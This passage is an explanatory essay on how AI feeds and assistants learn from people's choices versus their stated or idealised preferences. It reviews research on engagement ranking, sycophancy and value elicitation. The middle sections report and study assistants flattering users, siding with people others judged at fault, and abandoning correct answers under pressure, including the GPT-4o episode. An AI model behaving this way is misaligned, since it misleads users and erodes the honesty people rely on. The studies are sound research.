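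In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues report that participants voted differently from the comparison group about a year after the weekend, which they attribute to greater political engagement. This doesn't show that participants kept their new opinions on immigration or bonds, since someone can become more engaged and vote differently without remembering much of what they decided on either issue.

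These voters came much closer to growing up together than the students who reconsidered their gambles, but they were still far from an extrapolated humanity. They had a few days instead of decades, and they went home with the same characters and much the same self-control. The organisers chose the topics, the briefing papers and the experts, just as the designers of an extrapolation would have to choose which influences to allow. The voters also discussed policies that a government could adopt within a few years, which is the middle of Armstrong's three levels. He expects the worst disagreements when people plan the whole future, which nobody asked the voters in Texas to do.

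## What AI systems do when they learn from choices

The apps on Ruth's phone learn from what she does once she has picked it up. This doesn't require her to spend a weekend discussing her evenings with experts, which she won't do.

### How a feed learns what to show

A social media company records what people do with each post and uses the records to train a model that predicts how a particular person will respond to posts she hasn't seen. The app scores posts using these predictions and shows her the ones with the highest scores, and her responses go into the next round of training. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) was predicting ten kinds of response, including whether someone would reply to a post, share it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

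Suppose Ruth's app gives a post 1 point if she looks at it to the end and 4 points if she replies, each multiplied by the chance that she will. It has a photo from a friend abroad and a video of strangers humiliating one another:

photo: (1 × 0.3) + (4 × 0.1) = 0.70

video: (1 × 0.9) + (4 × 0.02) = 0.98

The app shows her the video first. Both sums are predictions of what she will do with a post in front of her, so the app ranks posts by her near-mode desires. The score doesn't depend on whether she will be glad she watched, or on her wish that she didn't enjoy such videos. She could press a button to say she doesn't want more of them, but Milli and colleagues observe that companies rarely get such signals.

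Companies usually judge changes to an app by behaviour as well. In an A/B test, they give some users the new version and others the old one, then compare how much each group uses the app.

### When more use means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a company trying only to make its users happy could still build a feed that wastes their time, a harm people often blame on advertising. This could happen if the company measured happiness by how much people used the feed.

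The user in their model has an impulsive part and a reflective part. Each video she finishes appeals to the impulsive part with probability p, and if it does, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective part decides whether to stay. The reflective part gets an average value of v from each video while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video, it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to it but still take up her time.

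On average, then, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants and p/(1 − p) that she doesn't:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective part of the user also determines whether she opens the app, based on what usually happens when she does. If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away.

Suppose that for Ruth v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and that the company can make its videos more tempting without making them better.

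| Chance that a video tempts her into another (p) | Videos she watches | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because she stays away | 0 |

A company that wanted her to watch as much as possible would stop at ten videos, which leaves her no better off than without the app. If it went past ten, she would suddenly quit, despite being one of its heaviest users.

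Ruth would also watch ten videos if none of them tempted her but they held her interest for longer, with q at 0.9. Her benefit would then be 10. Her visits are the same length in both cases, so the company can't tell from their length alone whether it has made her evening better or worse.

Temptation and quality can also rise together. If v rises steadily from 2 towards 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, Ruth's benefit increases from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when p is 0.55, then falls to nothing when p is about 0.9 and she is watching 14 or 15 videos. Until that peak, the company would be right to think that longer visits were doing her good. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a platform to a party host who refills whichever bowl is empty. This works well with salad, but some guests who keep eating the crisps may be hoping that he will take them away.

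Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would not choose 31% of their social media use in advance, which gives a rough idea of the scale. If that share applies to Ruth, she watches about two and a quarter unwanted videos on top of the five she wants, and her benefit falls from 5 to about 2.75.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that only the reflective part's gains count, which puts them on Alexander's side of the argument about which preferences are real. Someone who thinks the pleasure of the extra videos also counts would find a smaller loss, or none. The reflective part is closer to the Ruth who plans her evening in advance than to an idealised Ruth.

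### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's personalised feed showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten posts in the personalised feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in a random order, without knowing which set each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to see posts like it.

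The table shows how the personalised feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| What participants judged | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger they felt themselves | +0.27 |
| Happiness they felt themselves | +0.12 |
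| Their opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see posts like these | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see political posts like these | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the personalised feed. So the feed that kept people on the site longer was not the one they said they preferred for political posts. They did say they preferred it for posts in general, but only very slightly.

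These participants said whether they wanted more posts like the one in front of them, so they weren't describing their ideals in far mode. People's answers can therefore differ from their behaviour even when both concern something concrete and close at hand. Asking Ruth about her feed on Tuesday evening could still produce a different feed from watching her use it.

Milli and colleagues then built that different feed from the roughly twenty posts each person had judged, keeping the ten that person most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents was about as common as in Twitter's feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, they greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more of their own side.

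People's stated preferences, then, are not always more broad-minded than their clicks. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook. In that study, ranking by engagement favoured people of the user's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced this. People may favour their own political side deliberately.

One limit of the study is that half of the posts available for the alternative feed had come from Twitter's algorithm, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose from. Another is that the participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Their feelings about opponents may also have faded quickly, since large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months.

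### Assistants that learn from ratings

Chat assistants learn from people's judgements as well as from text. Developers first train a language model to continue many kinds of text. They then collect ratings of its replies, often by asking people which of two they prefer, and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those ratings. Finally, they adjust the language model to make replies with high predicted ratings more likely.

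Learning from choices rests on the same idea as the feed, that people's choices show what they value. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 widely cited papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and that 79% never defined "values".

A rating takes more thought than a click, but people usually give it before they have acted on the reply. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant whether it would be selfish to stay in tonight, and it tells her that she has earned a rest. She may well press the thumbs-up button right away. If she later regrets staying in, she is unlikely to go back and change her rating.

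Training on ratings can therefore encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with people or flattering them when something else would serve them better. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

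OpenAI added a reward for replies that earned a thumbs-up from users. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, for example, that an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest reply wins on the main signal alone, but if the two scores are added with equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 15 to 13.

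| Weight on main signal and on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% and 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Neither reply has changed, but training now favours the flattering one.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it, and the company went ahead. It later described this as "the wrong call". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

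OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up button. OpenAI doesn't report that the users who had liked the new version changed their minds. By its own account, it first followed its users' choices and then overruled them because the model had not met the company's expectations.

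### Whether people prefer flattery

Models from more than one company are sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the tests used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they are in the wrong. When other forum members had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

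Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an assistant that either supported or criticised them. People who got support felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the assistant again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels, read a single reply and wrote to the other person. Half of those who read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who read a critical one. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

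The live experiment compared a flattering assistant with a harshly critical one. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), shows that the critical assistant was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants had presumably behaved quite well in their quarrels, so the critical assistant gave them bad advice. A fair-minded assistant might have changed their views much less. The Reddit quarrels are better evidence that flattery misleads people, because other readers had already judged the person to be at fault.

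Each participant also talked to only one assistant, so nobody chose between them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful* addresses this with an experiment in which 500 people each talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant.

The 2026 paper reports that 54.6% of participants wanted to keep talking to the flattering AI, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. These participants tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than participants who chose either of the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

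Many of these people may just have wanted company. If Ruth wants comfort in the moment, a flattering assistant provides it, and she might keep using it even after learning that it flatters everyone. But if she wants to know whether she is neglecting her father, the assistant is a poor way to find out.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people describing in general terms what they want from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. To see how people respond to a truthful assistant in practice, Naveed and Fain gave the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions.

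| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated opinion | Accuracy when a user kept pushing a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The researchers also made a version that flattered users more mildly. About 400 people each used one of the four versions, either to discuss questions such as whether a four-day week should become standard or to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Extra flattery did not raise these ratings above those for the model's ordinary behaviour.

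This looks like people setting aside a stated ideal in near mode, but there are other possible explanations. The survey and the experiment involved different people. Participants in the experiment also had little chance to discover the value of accuracy, because they were discussing matters of opinion or polishing an email, and the finished emails showed no clear difference in quality. Someone who had relied on a wrong answer about her father's medicine might rate the assistants differently. And if people disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its honesty, a more tactful assistant could give them both accuracy and a manner they liked.

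Naveed and Fain found no clear difference in how often people changed their opinions either, but with about 50 people using each version in each task, they could have missed a modest one. They cite other experiments in which flattering assistants made people's political attitudes more extreme, or made it harder for them to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

### Ratings before and after regret

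A laboratory session is usually too short for people to regret taking advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for regret in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They used an AI model to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that might lead people to believe something false, leave moral judgements to Claude or act against their own values. In a typical example of the last, someone repeatedly asks Claude what to say to a partner and sends its words unaltered.

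Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Users generally asked Claude to decide for them and didn't resist when it did.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or taken on judgements that weren't their own. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote things like "it wasn't me". But users who had apparently come to believe something false and acted on it still gave above-average ratings.

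The fall in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. The search often identified these cases by signs of regret, so the people in them were likely to be unhappy, and the study didn't follow the same users from approval to regret. The continued approval from people with false beliefs is more revealing, because asking for ratings later would catch only the mistakes that people notice. An idealised version of the same person would know the facts and notice the other mistakes too.

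Developers can use a preference model instead of raw user ratings. Sharma and colleagues took 360 prompts designed to invite harmful replies, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and picked the ones that a standard preference model scored highest. Selecting replies this way made harmful ones neither much more nor much less common. The preference model didn't reward harmful replies as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably discourage them.

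### The case for learning from choices

Despite these results, there is a good case for learning from what people choose. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, if none of the content appeals to people's impulsive side, those who stay longer because it keeps their interest benefit more. Twitter's feed contained a lot of anger, but people still wanted its posts very slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed.

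Choices are also harder to fake than statements. Ruth can easily say that she loves documentaries, but watching one takes an hour. She has less reason to show off to an app than to a friend or a researcher if nobody else can see what she watches.

The strongest attraction of learning from choices may be that designers don't have to decide how people ought to live. To call a reply flattery, someone has to say what a better reply would have been. Cheng and colleagues relied partly on Reddit users' verdicts, which they accept may reflect the norms of a particular group. Sharma and colleagues worry about assistants that defer to users' requests, but they also warn that an assistant can disempower people by replacing their values with its own, even when this is well intended.

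Designers still have a great deal of influence over a system that learns from choices. If Ruth's app gave 10 points for a reply instead of 4, the photo from her friend would score 1.3 and the video 1.1, so she would see the photo first. The company would have changed what she sees first by valuing replies more, without any change in her behaviour. A system may also change what people want, in which case it has partly caused their later choices.

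A company could give more weight to choices people make with some thought, such as whom to follow or whether to come back tomorrow. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, Ruth's reflective part decides whether to open the app, so her return shows she expects some benefit. But it doesn't show how much, because she would return for a benefit of 1 as readily as for 5. People also said they would return to Cheng's flattering assistant. Milli and colleagues mention a method that counts passive behaviour only to the extent that it predicts what users say they value. This seems more promising because it uses each kind of evidence to check the other.

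By late 2026, developers had reduced sycophancy but not eliminated it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to testing for it before each release and to holding back a model that behaved badly even if users liked it. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Yet in Naveed and Fain's tests, published in November 2026, a model with no special instructions still gave in on many questions when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer. Human ratings remain central to training, but developers now often combine them with examples generated from written principles.

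## What AI systems do when they are aimed at ideals

Ruth's app could rank posts by what she says she would like to see instead of by what keeps her watching. It might show her more news of her friends and fewer videos of strangers humiliating one another. She might be grateful, or she might get bored and switch to another app. The closest experiment to this used news articles.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

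In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommendation systems, one aimed at what people actually wanted to read and the other at what they would ideally want to read.

To train the systems, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts about news articles. They rated how likely they were to read each article now, how likely they were to save it for later, how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. The systems learned to take someone's read-now and save-for-later ratings of 42 articles and predict how much that person would actually or ideally want to read each of the other ten.

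In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 articles. Each was then recommended one of the other ten, either the one that one of the systems predicted they would most want or one picked at random. They could accept the recommendation or choose a random article instead. Whichever they chose, everyone had to read the recommended article, so the reactions didn't come only from people who had been keen to read it.

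Both systems beat the random recommendations on every measure. To compare them with each other, Khambatta and colleagues looked at the 2,504 people for whom the two systems would have picked different articles. For example, the ideal system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual system was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

| Measure (ratings are on a seven-point scale) | Aimed at actual preferences | Aimed at ideal preferences |
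|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Each system did best on the measures closest to its own target. People enjoyed the articles they actually wanted, and felt better off after reading the ones they ideally wanted. But nobody checked later whether they were better off. Someone may say that an article on saving money left her better off because such articles are meant to do that, whether or not she goes on to save any.

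Willingness to return and to pay are fairer tests, because they don't obviously favour either system. The ideal system scored higher on both, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with more than a third for feeling better off. Participants also only had to say that they would come back, and people don't always follow through on such intentions. For example, people add serious films to their rental lists, but then keep them at home for longer than other films.

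The experiment may also understate how much people give up when a system follows their ideals instead of their actual preferences. When Khambatta and colleagues checked the systems against the ratings of the original 898 people, the ideal system's picks scored 14.8 points higher out of 100 than the actual system's on how much people would ideally want to read them, and only 4.4 points lower on how much they actually wanted to. A social media company with years of records could target actual preferences much more accurately, so users who switched from its feed to an ideal one might give up more.

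For roughly four in ten of the people who received a recommendation from one of the two systems, both systems would have picked the same article, so these people had nothing to give up. About 4,300 people received such a recommendation, if the researchers divided participants evenly among the three groups. The two systems would presumably agree more often on an ordinary day's news, since the researchers chose these ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed a lot.

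There is weak evidence that reading an ideal article can make people want to read more like it. Among participants who would have declined the recommendation but had to read the article anyway, those with an ideal recommendation said they were more likely to read similar articles in future. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and the evidence that these participants differed from the others was borderline (p = .050).

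The "ideal" ratings in this experiment are stated ideals. If Ruth told such a system that she would ideally read about long novels, it would recommend articles about them, even though she has only talked herself into admiring long novels. It could not detect that she would drop this ideal if she thought about it.

Khambatta and colleagues suggest letting users ask for more of some subjects and less of others, regardless of what they click on. They expect companies to resist, because a feed that gets fewer clicks earns less from advertising. A test with one article in one sitting can't show whether people would keep using a feed based on their ideals for months. Much of the later research on stated and actual preferences is about AI agents that act on a person's behalf, which raises the question of how people should tell an agent what they want.

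### Telling an AI and showing it

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared an AI given people's past choices with one given their written instructions. The 267 American participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. With those choices still in view, they then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had a reason to write good instructions, because the AI's choices could determine their bonus. Later they made 13 new choices themselves, and Ellis and Huang counted how many of these each AI had predicted.

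The AI was Claude Opus 4.5, and its accuracy depended on what it knew about the person.

| What the AI had | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The AI did slightly better when given earlier choices than when given instructions. Out of 13 questions, it got about 9.6 right with the choices, 9.2 with the instructions and 8.5 with neither. It did as well with two earlier choices as with the instructions, as long as those choices came from the harder questions.

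Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. The instructions Claude wrote did about as well as people's choices, so words can convey the information in those choices. Claude's instructions were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for people's own. But when Ellis and Huang repeated the test with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than people's own.

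Choices had the largest advantage over descriptions among people whose choices followed patterns like the one Allais described. People who showed none of these patterns conveyed their preferences about as well by describing them as by choosing. Caution that depends on the odds takes longer to explain than wanting the highest average payment, which a person can say in one sentence.

Participants were also poor at judging which method suited them. The AI did better with their choices for 46% of participants, better with their instructions for 28%, and equally well with either for the rest. When participants had to pick one to give the AI, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not clearly better than chance.

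Ellis and Huang marked the AI by what people went on to choose, so following an ideal counted as correct only if the person also followed it. Suppose Ruth tells the AI always to take the lottery with the higher average payment, then picks a safer one herself on the next question. The AI follows her rule and is marked wrong. Yet when Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people that their choices broke a rule they had accepted, people often changed the choices to fit the rule. Some of the AI's mistakes may therefore have been what the person would have chosen on reflection, while others must have come from vague instructions. The experiment can't separate the two, so its result shouldn't be read as evidence against ideals.

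Small lotteries also involve little temptation and no duty to anyone. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preference may be unclear when their words and choices differ because of present bias or a wish to look good, and they leave such cases to future research. Ruth's evenings are one such case.

Ellis and Huang also found that the choices and the instructions led Claude to different predictions about a quarter of the time. When Claude had both kinds of information in these cases, its predictions followed the instructions 67% of the time. GPT-5.4's did so in 49% of its own conflicting cases. Ellis and Huang suspect that the difference comes from Anthropic's practice of training Claude on written principles, though they didn't test this. Whatever the cause, two assistants with the same information about Ruth might differ in whether they rely on what she says or what she has done.

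### Asking people to reflect first

If people struggle to say what they want, a system could help them work it out before it learns from them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this. In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a simulated farmer pick apples on a small grid shared with three others, and decided whether it was behaving "respectfully".

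Each person began by judging a few varied examples and explaining the verdicts. A language model then guessed what the person was paying attention to, such as whether the farmer stayed on its own land, and suggested other things that might matter. The person replied, and anyone who had changed their mind could go through the examples again. Next, the system asked about a new example that it couldn't classify with confidence. It chose this example by calculating

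uncertainty = 1 − |chance of "respectful" − chance of "disrespectful"|

If the system gives one example a 90% chance of being respectful and a 10% chance of being disrespectful, the uncertainty is 1 − (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2. If it gives another example 55% and 45%, the uncertainty is 1 − (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.9, so it asks about the second example. Finally, a language model given the whole conversation judged new examples on the person's behalf.

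The conversation took about 16 minutes. Afterwards each person labelled 50 scenarios, and the system matched their verdicts with 68% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. A version without the reflective dialogue scored 59%. People meant very different things by respect: they used 12 criteria between them, and only one pair of participants used the same set. A model trained on everybody's verdicts together did no better than guessing.

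In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The reflective system again did better than the version without reflection, by 65% to 53%, although with so few people the true difference could be from 4 to 27 points. An ordinary model reached 79%, but it was trained on 30 of each person's verdicts, while the reflective system used only six examples. When people can easily give more verdicts, collecting them may work better than a conversation.

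Reflection did change some people's minds. In the first study, seven of the 21 people went through the examples again, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. This makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because people labelled the test scenarios after the conversation. If the system had persuaded someone to adopt a new definition, it would then do well at predicting verdicts based on that definition. The figures show that the system could predict what people thought at the end of the conversation, but not whether the conversation had brought their views closer to what they would think after a year.

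Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask people about their values directly. They define a value as something a person looks for when choosing, at least partly for its own sake. If you are picking a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy counts as a value.

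In their method, a chatbot interviews people about how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. If someone answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made and what they paid attention to at the time. The method looks for people's ideals in the details of what they have done. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some people began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection cared about whether the girl had chances to consult trusted people with more experience of life.

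Participants then compare values and say which is wiser in a given situation. One value is wiser than another for a person if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the other. For example, Ruth might at first decide how to spend her evenings by asking what a good daughter would do. If she learned to ask what her father enjoys, she might find that this was what had mattered about being a good daughter, and stop asking what a good daughter would do. Klingefjord and colleagues combine many such judgements into a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations.

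A trial of the method used a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these people as experts.

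Such broad approval is encouraging on questions this divisive, but people were approving of the process and the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later, so nobody in the trial saw how an AI would behave if it followed the graph. Some of the agreement may disappear once people see that. People on both sides of the abortion debate can approve of helping the girl find wise advisers, and then disagree about which advisers the AI should suggest.

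*Full-Stack Alignment* makes this method part of a larger research programme. Edelman and colleagues argue that records of choices mix people's values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Written principles can be too vague to guide an AI. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether the AI should supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas behind them. Edelman and colleagues would prefer more structured descriptions of values, but concede that these are "still mostly theoretical".

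### What developers ask of their models

The largest developers rely on written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long description of how it wants Claude to behave, which it also uses in training. The document comes closer to asking for an idealised preference than OpenAI's announced principles do. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are those "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can just supply it. The case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. Ruth might be happy for Claude to write all her letters to the tax office but, on reflection, not want it to write her letters to her father.

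Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, not in the way a feed is. They want people to come away feeling better off, the outcome on which the ideal recommender did best. They also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and they list moralising and paternalism among the things people find disrespectful. So if Ruth asks for something to watch at seven on Tuesday, Claude should presumably help her find it without a lecture about her father. But if she has told Claude that she is trying to cut down, the rule about reliance gives it a reason to mention that.

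The rule doesn't specify how much reflection is required. Ruth might endorse a habit after a minute's thought, reject it after a month, and endorse it again after learning what happened to people who gave it up. Claude has to guess from what she has told it, and may guess differently in another conversation.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company lists five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes another of the five, human agency, as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". A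 new passage covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what someone prefers.

These principles mostly concern what a person intends now, interpreted with some attention to context. A model following them could take into account Ruth's frequent complaints about her evenings, but they give it less reason than Anthropic's rule does to consider what she would think of those evenings on reflection.

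Both companies admit that their documents describe an aim, which their models may not fully meet. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that the company is exploring new ways to train them. The revised Spec may not help a model much when the right answer is unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it similar in substance to the old version and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers.

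Testing whether people would endorse their reliance on an assistant is harder than testing for flattery. Sharma and colleagues came fairly close by looking for regret in conversations with Claude, but they could find only the regrets that people mentioned. Researchers could test this more directly by showing people some of their own conversations a few months later, telling them how things turned out, and asking whether they would want the same help again. Even then, participants would spend at most an afternoon reflecting.

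### How much these systems improve the person

These systems differ in how much they add to a person before taking their answer.

| System | What it adds before taking the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Khambatta's ideal recommender | Nothing beyond the word "ideally" |
| Ellis and Huang's written instructions | At least a minute to write, with earlier choices in view |
| Blair's reflective dialogue | About 16 minutes of examples, questions and suggestions |
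| Klingefjord's moral graph | An interview, then a look at other people's values |
| Claude's constitution | Whatever reflection Claude imagines the person doing |

The first four record what real people say, in some cases after a little thought. The last refers to a hypothetical judgement but gives no procedure for working it out. None computes an idealised preference in Railton's or Yudkowsky's sense. If people like what these systems do, that is evidence about stated ideals and short reflection, and may not carry over to a system that acted on what people would want after decades of learning.

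Even a few minutes of questions could still help Ruth. In a dialogue like Blair's, the system might ask whether she enjoys long novels or only likes the idea of having read them, and she might cross them off her list. But it could not tell her that her father finds midweek visits tiring, because neither she nor the system knows it. These methods all work mainly with what people already know or can say about themselves, but the simplest step in most accounts of idealisation is to add facts that people lack.

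Researchers could go a little further by recording what people choose before and after serious reflection, as Benjamin and colleagues did with retirement investments, and training a model to predict the later answers from the earlier ones. The model would estimate a very modest idealised preference, and researchers could check its predictions against the answers of people who had reflected. It would have the same limits as those experiments, in which some reconsidered answers changed again within weeks. There are no later answers to train on for the longer improvements on Yudkowsky's list, such as fifty more years of growing up with other people.

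## What to do when the ideal and the desire conflict

An assistant like Claude can do little more than advise Ruth. A much more powerful AI might control what her phone shows her, whether a car is waiting outside, and even how tempting she finds the sofa. It would need a rule for what to do when her idealised preference conflicts with her choice.

Ruth's evenings are a poor test of such a rule, because no answer would do her much harm. Three other cases are more revealing.

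In one example from Arbital, a man asks you to fetch him some orange juice, not knowing that the juice in the fridge is poisonous. There is also some lemonade, which he would happily drink.

In another case, Mimi, the heroin addict who wants not to want heroin, asks for a dose. She regretted the last one and will regret this one.

A fictional man called Simon sincerely believes that he ought to live like a hermit, alone in an unheated room on bread and water. He would hate it, and tonight he orders a curry and invites some friends round. If Simon would give up this ideal on learning how miserable it would make him, his idealised preference would be for the curry and there would be no conflict. So suppose he already knows it would make him miserable, and would still hold the ideal after any amount of reflection.

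### Five rules

The simplest rule is to give people what they choose. Simon would get his curry, but Mimi would also get her heroin and the man would get his poison. Yudkowsky imagines giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, then grants it once Fred tells it to stop arguing. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him.

*People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled*, an online critique of CEV, defends a milder version. It argues that an AI should follow people's actual present values, because it may be wrong about their future values and will influence those values anyway. This would save the man with the juice, who values his life, and might help Mimi, who already values being free of heroin. But the AI would have to decide which of Mimi's present wants to treat as her values, so it would no longer simply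 be following her choice.

An AI that follows the ideal instead of the desire would bring the man lemonade and get Mimi treated, but it would also cancel Simon's curry and send his friends home. The actual Simon shares the idealised Simon's ideal, so we can't object that the idealised Simon is a stranger. Simon might even be grateful to the AI whenever he thought about his life in general terms, but resent it at every meal.

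Hanson prefers a bargain between the ideal and the desire because, as *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* argues, people overestimate both how far they can change what they want and how much they would like to change it. This applies to Simon. A bargain might let him live as a hermit for part of the week.

Adding up the two sides' benefits would require a common unit, which was the difficulty with the agent in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*. A standard rule from game theory, due to John Nash, avoids this by choosing the deal that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. Suppose each comfortable evening is worth 5 units to Simon's everyday desires, and each austere one is worth 2 to his ideal:

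3 comfortable evenings: (3 × 5) × (4 × 2) = 120

4 comfortable evenings: (4 × 5) × (3 × 2) = 120

5 comfortable evenings: (5 × 5) × (2 × 2) = 100

The best deals divide the week almost equally, and they would still do so if we counted each of the ideal's units twice.

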